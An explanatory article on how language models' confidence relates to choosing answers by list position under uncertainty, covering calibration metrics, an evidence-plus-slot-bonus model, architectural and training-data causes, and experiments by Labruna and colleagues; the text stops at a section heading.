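# Language model confidence and choice by position when the answer is uncertain

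## Confidence, calibration and position bias explained

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People use these models to answer exam questions, sort documents and judge which of two essays is better, tasks that often require the model to pick one answer from a short list. Anyone relying on that answer would want to know how likely it is to be right, and whether the model would have picked it if the list had been in a different order. Researchers study the first question as calibration and the second as position bias. The two subjects overlap when the model has no good way to find the answer.

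*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on fifty questions that nobody could answer without having been there, including one about the colour of a kiosk at a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Suppose the options are green, blue, grey and red, and a model must return a letter and a probability. It returns A (green) and 25%. When the list is shuffled so that red comes first, the model again returns A, which now means red, and 25%. Its reply stays the same through twenty more shuffles.

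Real models show both halves of this behaviour. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that models tend to fall back on 25% for such questions. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked Grok 3, a model from the company xAI, to choose among four meaningless identifiers in changing orders, and it chose the first one in all 50 usable replies. (These were different tasks, so the kiosk case is an illustration and not a result.)

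The 25% confidence is accurate, since a blind guess among four options has one chance in four of being right, and picking the first option is no worse than picking any other. But a reader who sees "25%" would probably expect the model to choose green, blue, grey and red about equally often for a given order, and it doesn't.

### How a model picks a letter

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An option letter such as A is usually a single token. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

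$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The exponentials are roughly 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. If the four tokens were the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question, the model would give A the highest probability but still give B .33.

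A decoding method then picks one letter using the four probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always returns A. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it returns A 44% of the time and D 8% of the time. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, controls how close sampling is to greedy decoding. With the same four scores, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of A to .59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to .95, which is close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four probabilities are nearly equal, at .27, .26, .24 and .23.

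Most text that people see from language models is produced by some form of sampling, but research on multiple-choice answers often skips this step. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, read the probabilities of the option letters from open models and took the most probable letter as the answer. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) did the same in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. With this method, the same probabilities always give the same letter.

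### Token confidence and reported confidence

Token confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the option it picks, which is .44 in the example above. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this measure for GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model whose interface returns the logarithm of each token's probability, which can be exponentiated to get the probability itself. For answers several tokens long, Kim and Kang's *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because of their length.

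The probability a model gives an answer is less objective than it looks, because it depends on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang held the answers fixed and changed only the preceding prompt, the average token score rose from .149 to .732. The letter with the highest probability may also differ from the answer the model then writes, because the reply can open with "Sure" or with a refusal. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found such mismatches on about half the questions of one benchmark for a small Llama 2 chat model, though that model is now old. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, may already have settled on an answer in that chain. A probability read afterwards then describes how firmly the last token follows from the reasoning, and is a poor guide to how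 open the question was at the start.

Reported confidence is simpler to get because researchers can ask the model for it. The prompt that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used requests a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that "25 means you are guessing randomly among the 4 options". This method works on any model, including commercial ones whose makers withhold the token probabilities. But the model generates the reported number as it does any other text, so the number need not match the probability of the letter next to it. Telling the model that 25 means guessing may also lead it to answer 25, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may partly reflect instruction-following.

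Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that people and most software see only the generated text, so they act on reported confidence. Token confidence matters to researchers and to systems with direct access to the probabilities.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

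The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

A score of zero means perfect calibration. The score depends on where the bin edges fall, and a model can easily get a good one by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

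The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and the expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the true chance of being right. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

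Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Unlike calibration, it depends only on the order of the confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

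Calibration does not bring discrimination with it, as a small invented example shows. Three models each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| Model | Confidence it states | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Split | 100% on five, all right; 40% on five, two right | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Inflated | 99% on the seven right; 95% on the three wrong | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

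Flat is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a user with time to double-check three answers would not know which three to pick. Inflated has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, yet a user who knew to check every answer below 97% would catch every mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment because the ranking gives no interpretable probability. That seems too harsh for the common case where someone only has to decide which answers to check, but the criticism is fair for Inflated, since nobody is told the 97% threshold in advance.

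Now go back to guessing. Someone who guesses at random among four options and says 25% each time is right a quarter of the time, for a squared error of $(0.25-1)^2 = 0.5625$, and wrong three quarters of the time, for a squared error of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. The expected Brier score is

$$\tfrac14(0.5625) + \tfrac34(0.0625) = 0.1875$$

If the guesser states some other probability $q$, the expected score becomes $(q-0.25)^2 + 0.1875$. Claiming 50% gives an expected score of 0.25 and claiming 90% gives 0.61, so the guesser does best by stating 25%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use 0.1875 as a baseline because a model that scores above it would have done better to pick at random and state 25% confidence.

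That calculation does not depend on how the guesser chose. A model that always takes the first slot and says 25% also averages 0.1875, provided the correct answers fall evenly across the slots. Its expected calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a guesser who rolls a fair die. The kiosk model therefore passes a calibration test despite having the strongest possible position bias. Detecting that bias requires reordering the options.

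### Position bias, label bias and flips

Position bias is a preference for an option because of its position in the list. Label bias is a preference for an option because of its letter or number, regardless of position. An ordinary list confounds the two because A is always first. Zheng and colleagues separated them by shuffling the letters independently of the positions, and by removing the letters. Satla and Nagaraj used the arbitrary labels ZK, MP, RV and QT and changed the order of the options. Grok 3 favored the first position, while a Cohere Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies even though RV moved up and down the list. Many audits don't separate the two biases, so an unexplained preference for "A" in those audits could be either.

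Suppose a model is asked which river is longer, (A) the Rhine or (B) the Elbe, and correctly answers A. The rivers are then swapped so that the Elbe is (A), and the model answers A again. Ok and colleagues count this as a flip because they compare the content of the answers, which changed from the Rhine to the Elbe, rather than the letters. By this definition, a model that answers A under every order flips on every question.

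There are two ways to score accuracy on such pairs. Per-order accuracy counts each presentation separately, so the Rhine question gets half a point. Both-orders accuracy gives credit only if the model is right both times, so the question gets nothing. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for models that compare two research proposals, and notes that random guessing scores 50% on per-order accuracy and 25% on both-orders accuracy. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) uses a related measure, position consistency, which is the share of items on which the model selects the same answer before and after the swap, whether or not that answer is right.

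Suppose a model reliably solves 60 out of 100 two-option questions and has to guess on the other 40. On average, its scores depend on how it guesses:

| Guessing on the other 40 | Per-order accuracy | Both-orders accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first slot | 80% | 60% | 40 |
| A fresh coin toss each time | 80% | 70% | 20 |
| The same answer in either order, right half the time | 80% | 80% | 0 |

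Per-order accuracy does not distinguish a first-slot habit from random guessing. Both-orders accuracy does, because a model that always picks the first slot would score 0%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model in the last row never changes its answer when the order changes, but it gives the same wrong answer twice on 20 questions, so its stability is not clear evidence of knowledge. Stability can come as easily from a fixed bias about content.

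In the coin-toss row, twenty answers changed with no preference for either slot, so a flip does not prove position bias. Ok and colleagues therefore report both the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes with the order, and positional skew, which measures how unevenly the changing answers fall across the slots. For longer lists, they rotate the options so that each one appears in each slot once. Satla and Nagaraj instead account for randomness by also resending the unchanged prompt and measuring how many more answers change under reordering than under repetition.

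A model's accuracy limits its flip rate. Every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so with $K$ options and accuracy $A$ averaged over the rotations, the flip rate cannot exceed $K(1-A)$. A model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them, however it behaves when guessing. A low flip rate on an easy test is therefore weak evidence about how often the model flips on hard questions.

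### Three gaps between confidence and choice

When confidence and choice "diverge", the word can refer to any of three gaps, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A model can spread its confidence across several letters, but it must pick only one. Greedy decoding returns the most probable letter, whether its probability is .26 or .99, so a slight lean towards one position can be enough to determine the answer. A related failure appears when the prompt specifies the odds. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to output "1" 49% of the time and "0" otherwise, and the models nearly always output "0". In the kiosk case, the gap between graded confidence and a single pick could account for the whole result, and the reported 25% would still be accurate.

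Reported confidence can also differ from token confidence. When models rate each of four mutually exclusive options in turn, their confidences can add up to far more than 100%, which the softmax probabilities of four letters cannot do. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found average totals from about 135% to 315%, depending on the method and on who had supposedly given the answer. The two measures can also differ in calibration. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.561 for reported confidence and 0.429 for token confidence, while in English the two were about equal. Such comparisons need care because asking for a confidence can change the answer. In that study, the two prompts led to the same choice on only 73% of the African-language questions.

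Finally, low confidence does not always stop a model from answering. In a forced choice, the model must return one of the listed letters even at 25% confidence. When it may choose "I don't know" or withhold the answer, low confidence still may not lead it to do so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense repeat an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks reward guessing. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, so a blind pick among four options scores a quarter of a point on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Reporting 25% confidence and returning a letter is consistent under forced choice, but it would be much harder to defend if "I don't know" were an option and wrong answers carried a real penalty.

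## Why a near-tie is settled by position: the theory

The kiosk model always answers A and always reports 25%. A sum of two terms, put through the softmax, produces both behaviors, even though they look contradictory. The same sum can also be used to measure how much of a choice came from position.

### Evidence plus a bonus

Suppose the logit of option $i$ is

$$u_i = e_i + b_{s(i)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the evidence, meaning everything about the option's content that raises or lowers its score, and $b_{s(i)}$ is a fixed bonus for the slot $s(i)$ that the option occupies. Reordering the list changes which option gets which bonus. We assume that it does not change any $e_i$, which is probably the weakest assumption here.

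In the kiosk question no colour has more evidence than another, so every $e_i$ is 0. If the first slot has a bonus of 0.1 and the others have none, the exponentials are 1.105, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives the first option 26.9% and each of the others 24.4%. Sampling would pick the first slot about 27 times in 100, and it would take a couple of thousand trials to tell that from chance. Greedy decoding would pick the first slot every time, even with a bonus of 0.01, because in an exact tie the choice depends only on which slot has the largest bonus.

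Psychometricians have long treated position as an added term in tests of people. Their linear logistic test model treats a question's difficulty as the sum of separate components. *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?* (2017) used this model to estimate the difficulty of answer slots a to d in a high-stakes exam and found very slight differences. For language models, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes slot preference as a static offset that differs from model to model. PriDe, a correction method from Zheng and colleagues, similarly treats the preference as a separate component.

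Some evidence suggests that the two terms are separate. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options of legal exam questions without the questions. GPT-5.6 had almost no slot preference and used clues in the options the most, while Claude Sonnet, which had the largest slot preference, used them less. Slot preference therefore isn't just what remains when a model can't use content.

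An option's letter can also give it a bonus. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the effect to letters, whereas *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that slots mattered more than letters on its legal questions. On an ordinary list, where A always comes first, the letter and slot bonuses add up to a single number, so the arithmetic is the same.

### Two options in two orders

With two options X and Y, only two differences matter. One is the evidence gap $\Delta = e_X - e_Y$, and the other is the bonus $b$ that the first slot has over the second. The log-odds of X, which are the logarithm of its probability divided by Y's, come to

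$$L_1 = \Delta + b \ \text{ (X first)}, \qquad L_2 = \Delta - b \ \text{ (X second)}$$

Suppose both $\Delta$ and $b$ are positive, so X has the better evidence and the model leans towards the first slot. X wins when it comes first. When it comes second, it wins only if $\Delta$ is larger than $b$. The answer therefore flips exactly when the bonus exceeds the evidence gap. (If either number is negative, compare their absolute sizes.)

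The two orders also give two equations in two unknowns, so anyone with access to the token probabilities can solve for both:

$$\Delta = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}$$

Suppose a model gives the Rhine a 70% chance of being the longer river when the Rhine comes first and 45% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.20, so the evidence gap is their average, 0.32, and the bonus for coming first is half their difference, 0.52. Because the bonus is larger than the evidence gap, the model's answer changes with the order. Evidence alone would have given the Rhine 58%. If the evidence gap were 2 and the bonus stayed at 0.52, the Rhine would get 93% in one order and 81% in the other, so the model would choose it in both.

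A constant bonus should therefore produce many flips among close options and few elsewhere, so a model's flip rate should depend on both the size of its bias and the number of near-ties in the test. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, attributed order effects to uncertainty between a model's top choices, and looked for placements of the top two options that would amplify or reduce the bias. The best placement depended on the model and the number of options, as expected if each model has its own set of bonuses.

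When a list has more than two options, rotating them until each has been in every slot gives every option the same bonuses. Differences between the options' average log probabilities over the rotations are therefore differences in evidence. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) scored each item of a three-option social-bias test in all three rotations. Using a single fixed rotation changed the measured overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, yet 7.8% of the items switched between abstaining and answering when the options moved. These two figures are consistent with a modest bonus acting on a minority of near-ties, but also with other explanations.

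### What the bonus does to confidence

With evenly spread answers, a model that picks the first slot in a four-way tie is right 25% of the time. Its token confidence is higher than that, by an amount that depends on the bonus:

| Bonus for the first slot | Token confidence | Greedy picks of the first slot | Excess over 25% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.2% | all | 0.2 points |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | all | 1.9 points |
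| 0.5 | 35.5% | all | 10.5 points |
| 1 | 47.5% | all | 22.5 points |
| 2 | 71.1% | all | 46.1 points |

A bonus of 0.1 raises the expected Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.1879, a difference that few calibration tests would detect. A model can therefore be well calibrated and still choose by position, at least while the bonus is small.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect good calibration after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If the model systematically gave its more probable outputs too much probability, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would lower this average, so a well-trained model should have little of this error left. The paper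 reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on questions with options A to D, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

This argument does not involve position, and a small bonus for one position hardly changes the loss. In a four-way tie where the correct answer is equally likely to be in any position, adding 0.1 to one position's logit raises the loss from 1.3863 to 1.3872. Pretraining would therefore do very little to remove such a small preference, even though greedy decoding would pick that position every time.

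A larger bonus harms calibration mostly in near-ties. If the evidence in the Rhine example is calibrated, the Rhine is right 58% of the time. The model picks the Rhine with 70% confidence in one order and the Elbe with 55% confidence in the other, so its confidence averages 62.5% and its accuracy 50%. With the larger evidence gap, it picks the Rhine in both orders, with 93% and 81% confidence. The evidence supports 88%, so overconfidence in one order nearly cancels underconfidence in the other.

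The formula describes token confidence, and applying it to reported confidence requires an assumption about where the reported number comes from. If the number reflects the evidence alone, a model in a four-way tie reports 25% however large its position bonus is. The bonus distorts the number only if the number includes it, as though coming first were evidence that an option is correct. A model with a bonus of 2 would then report 71% for a blind guess. Overconfidence is not in itself a sign of position bias, because something unrelated to position, such as training that favours confident-sounding answers, could also inflate the number.

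### A bonus from the architecture

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process tokens in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens, with weights that sum to 1. Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

To illustrate the mask's effect, suppose each of four tokens spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token draws 25% of its content from each of the four. After two layers, it draws 52% from the first token, 27% from the second, 15% from the third and 6% from itself, because the tokens it attends to already contain content from the first. After three layers, the first token's share is 72%.

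Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of attention layers whose weight matrices stay within fixed limits, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text. Positional encodings, which give the network the distances between tokens, counteract this by weakening attention to distant tokens. If that attention decays exponentially at a rate $m$ per token, the most influential token after $t$ layers is about $t/(e^m - 1)$ places back. With $m = 1$, that is about 6 places after 10 layers and 17 places after 30.

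Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to match a query to one of eight items and return that item's label. The matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions, so the training data favoured none of them. For the test, they put identical items in two positions, with different labels, and counted only one label as right. This created a nearly pure tie, since the two items differed only in position and label. The networks did better when the right label belonged to the earlier item, and adding layers strengthened the effect.

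However, real models don't draw everything from the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains this by adding residual connections, through which each token keeps its existing content and adds what attention brings in. If every token in the four-token example keeps half its content at each layer, then after two layers the last token draws 26%, 19%, 16% and 39% from the four positions. This profile is U-shaped, with more drawn from the ends than from the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the balance between old and new content in each layer of ten open models, and predicted how much each position would influence the next token. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

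This is far from showing that option A gets a higher score because of its position. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, object that attention-based methods reveal how information moves inside the network but don't measure a token's effect on the prediction. Herasimchyk and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing their profiles with measured influence, but they leave the link to task performance for future work. Influence also differs from preference, since a token that strongly influences the output could lower an option's score as easily as raise it.

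The architecture makes unequal treatment of the slots likely but doesn't determine which slot benefits. An option list usually comes near the end of a prompt, after the instructions and the question, so a U-shaped profile would often give the last option more influence than the first. But *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT models, Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. Those models are old now, but they show that the favoured slot can differ even between two models from the same company.

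### A bonus from uneven answer keys

Training data could supply the direction. Suppose the correct answer sits in slot $s$ in a fraction $\pi_s$ of the multiple-choice questions in a model's training text. A predictor that knows nothing else about a question minimises its loss by giving slot $s$ probability $\pi_s$. When there is evidence as well, Bayes' rule combines the two by adding logarithms, which makes the bonus

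$$b_s = \log \pi_s$$

So a good statistical learner would arrive at the additive form. It would learn the bonus of 0.1 in the kiosk example from answer keys that put the correct answer first 26.9% of the time and spread the rest evenly over the other positions.

Human answer keys can be much more uneven than that. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001) found that people who write a single question put the correct answer in a middle position up to three or four times as often as at an end. A ratio of three to one corresponds to a bonus of 1.1. Professional test-makers even out their keys, which removes most of the skew, but much of the text on the internet has not been edited this way. Language models also skew answer positions when they write questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek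 models at B, and Gemini models at B and C, while D was rare almost everywhere. Questions like these could end up in the training data of later models.

Human-written answer keys favour the middle, but most of the models in *SCOPE* favoured an end, so skewed human keys are unlikely to be the whole explanation. None of these studies traced a model's preferred position to its training text. The nearest thing to a test is another experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained small networks on data in which the matching item was always first or last. Networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends, while those with only a causal mask learned to favour just the beginning, so the architecture may limit which skews in the data a network can learn.

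### Why grading leaves the habit alone

A preference for a slot doesn't explain why a model answers at all when it has nothing to go on. Kalai and colleagues blame how developers test models. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". Since developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, models that guess have an advantage over models that abstain.

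Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, but its error rate was above 75%, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. They then had four frontier models from 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This simple safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

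Their argument about whether to guess can be extended to how to guess. If the correct answers are evenly spread across positions, a blind guess scores the same on average in any position, so training for accuracy doesn't push a model away from always picking the first one.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose wouldn't change this. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 50% the deduction is one point, so a blind guess among four options averages −0.5 and abstaining is better. But a model that answers anyway averages −0.5 whether it picks the first slot or picks at random. Giving credit only when the model is right in every order of the options, as both-orders accuracy does for two options, would penalise always picking the first slot.

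The habit does lower accuracy when it overrides evidence. In the Rhine example, following the evidence would give the right answer 58% of the time, while picking the first slot in shuffled lists gives it half the time. The loss is small when the bonus is small. With two options, a bonus of 0.1 overrides only evidence gaps below 0.1, where the better option has at most a 52.5% chance of being right. The habit therefore lowers accuracy only on those questions, by at most 2.5 percentage points.

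### When choosing by position is rational

If answer keys are uneven, an option's position is evidence about whether it is correct, and someone with no other evidence can guess better by using it. Suppose the correct answer on a test is A 20% of the time, B 30%, C 30% and D 20%. Always guessing B is right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

People who take tests do lean this way. Attali and Bar-Hillel found that about 55% of wrong answers in a typical four-option test fall in the two middle slots, where even guessing would put 50%. (How much position affects human answers in general is still in dispute, according to Dartnell, Toledo and colleagues, in *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items*.)

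This defence works for a language model only if the position it favours is correct more often than chance. Always picking A on the imaginary test would be right 20% of the time, which is worse than chance. The bonus also has to be the right size. On this test B should get a bonus of 0.41 over A, and a model that gave it a bonus of 1 would sometimes pick B when the evidence for A was strong enough that it should have picked A.

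A carefully balanced answer key can also be exploited. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, describe an "underdog" strategy, in which a test-taker answers every question they can, counts how often each position has come up, and picks the rarest position for all the rest. In simulations on ten published SAT exams, this added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score. A model that gets each question in a separate prompt cannot use this strategy, because it requires seeing a whole section at once. Always preferring A would not work as a substitute, because the rarest position changes from section to section.

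Neither strategy helps when the options are shuffled at random. Every slot is then equally likely to hold the correct answer, wherever the answers to other questions fell, so the key justifies no bonus for any slot. Bar-Hillel and Attali point out that a test-taker with no evidence who guesses by position on a randomised key of $k$ options is right with probability exactly $1/k$. Shuffling therefore removes the reason to favour a position, but doing so in an exact tie still doesn't lower expected accuracy.

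### If order changes the evidence

The calculation assumes that $e_i$ is the same in every order, but the causal mask is a reason to doubt that. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that tokens can attend only to their own and earlier positions. If the Rhine is option A, its representation can't depend on the Elbe, which comes later, but the Elbe's representation can depend on the Rhine. Swapping the two reverses this. The final token can attend to both options in either order, but their representations will have changed. There is some evidence that order affects how models process the options, in addition to any bonus for the slot.

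With two options, the arithmetic would not reveal the problem, because two orders give two log-odds and the formula has two unknowns, so it fits any pair of numbers perfectly. If there were no bonus, and the evidence for the Rhine was 0.85 when it came first and −0.20 when it came second, the formula would still return an evidence gap of 0.32 and a bonus of 0.52.

With longer lists, we can check whether order only adds a fixed bonus to each slot. Four options in four rotations give twelve independent log-odds, three from each rotation, but the formula has only six free parameters: three evidence gaps and three differences between slots. If the formula fits poorly, order is doing something other than adding a fixed bonus. A two-option swap doesn't allow this check, so it is safer to treat the estimated bonus as the total effect of going first, whatever the cause.

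## Experiments that remove the evidence and watch the choice

If one slot has a fixed bonus, that bonus should decide few answers when the evidence is strong and many when it is weak. Labruna and colleagues tested this by removing the evidence in steps. They used the 7,609 test questions of SQuAD-it, an Italian dataset in which every question comes with a passage containing the answer. They gave each question two options and showed each pair to five models in both orders.

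At the easiest level, the model received the passage, the question, the right answer and a plausible wrong one. The middle level dropped the passage, so the model could draw only on its training. The hardest level also had no passage, and neither option was related to the question. Gemini 2, a Google model and one of the five tested, wrote all the wrong answers.

### Accuracy with and without the passage

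The first figure in each cell is accuracy when the right answer came first, and the second is accuracy when it came second.

| Model | With the passage | Without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% / 84.6% | 66.2% / 28.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.8% / 90.7% | 69.5% / 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0% / 90.9% | 76.5% / 61.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0% / 91.3% | 69.3% / 76.2% |
| Phi-4-14B | 92.3% / 91.2% | 63.7% / 76.1% |

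With the passage, the order of the answers made a difference of one or two points for every model except Llama, the smallest of the five. Removing the passage increased the difference for all five, from 9 points to 37 for Llama but only from 1 to 3 for Gemma. Gemini 2 and Phi-4 did better when the right answer came second, so removing the passage did not make every model favour the first position.

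The 37-point gap somewhat overstates Llama's slot preference. Without the passage, Llama gave 507 invalid replies when the right answer came first and 2,026 when it came second, and the published accuracies appear to count these as wrong. Among valid replies, Llama was right 71% of the time in one order and 39% in the other, still a gap of 32 points.

Accuracy is meaningless at the hardest level because neither option is right. A more useful measure is how often a model picked the first option in its valid replies, which can be calculated from the published accuracies and counts of invalid replies. A model with no preference for either position would pick the first option 50% of the time at every level.

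| Model | Passage given | Passage removed | Both options irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 66% | 86% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51% | 58% | 70% |
| Gemini 2 | 51% | 47% | 33% |
| Phi-4-14B | 51% | 44% | 70% |

In Llama, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2, the position preference gets stronger as the evidence gets weaker, roughly as the evidence-plus-bonus model predicts. Phi-4 doesn't fit that model. It leaned towards the second slot when the passage was missing and towards the first when both options were irrelevant, whereas a fixed bonus would always favour the same slot. The instructions were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the change. Either the bonus depends on what kind of text fills the slots, or order changes how Phi-4 reads the options.

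### The same models favour the second argument

Labruna and colleagues found a bigger reversal in 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The models saw a successful reply and a similar unsuccessful one, but not the post they answered, and had to pick the more persuasive reply. All five models did better when the successful reply came second. Gemma chose the successful reply 30.2% of the time when it came first and 82.3% when it came second. For Phi-4, the figures were 17.8% and 82.0%.

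Phi-4's accuracy averages 49.9% over the two orders, about the same as random guessing. But it answers correctly in both orders at most 17.8% of the time, the lower of its accuracies for each order, while random guessing would do so 25% of the time.

On a third task, the same models judged 14,346 pairs of long answers that people had rated for quality. Four of the five did better when the higher-rated answer came first, Llama by 46 points, while Gemini 2 did slightly better when it came second. Llama therefore favoured the first position on this task, although it favoured the second when judging arguments.

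Labruna and colleagues suggest that models trained on internet discussions may have learned that the stronger argument often comes later, as a rebuttal. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The prompts also differed in other ways. For example, the persuasion prompt called the options "Message 1" and "Message 2", whereas the other prompts used A and B.

### What three levels can establish

In Labruna and colleagues' data, the position preference was weak with the passage and, for most of the models, much stronger when both options were irrelevant. They write that position bias "grows exponentially" with uncertainty, but their three levels of uncertainty can't show this because they are ordered without numerical spacing. The same results could produce a straight line or a steep curve depending on where one puts the middle level on the axis.

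The researchers also never measured the models' confidence. "Low", "medium" and "high" uncertainty describe how they built the questions, and a model may well have known many of the answers without the passage. When they removed the passage, they also told the model to choose the more plausible option even if it thought neither was right, so both the evidence and the wording of the prompt changed between the first uncertainty level and the second. Each model answered each order only once, so some of the changed answers could be random variation, although that would not explain why 86% of Llama's picks went to one slot.

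The choice of models also limits these results. Three have between 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the two Gemini models are several generations old. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that moving the right answer to a different position affects larger models much less, so the effect sizes in these tables shouldn't be assumed to hold for current frontier models.

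Invalid replies were also far more common at the hardest level. When the passage was provided, no model gave more than 37 invalid replies in either order. With two irrelevant options, about a quarter of Llama's replies and more than a fifth of Gemini 2's were invalid. Labruna and colleagues interpret some of these replies as the model rejecting both options, and recommend adding a "neither" option in future tests.

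Other work makes that reading more likely. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral replies between 48% and 100% of the time. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests whether models share human illusions about time, found that smaller models had stronger position bias and gave more non-committal replies, and suggests that uncertainty may explain both. If so, the valid replies at the hardest level are a selected sample, drawn from cases where the model followed an instruction to choose.

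### Measuring how close the options are

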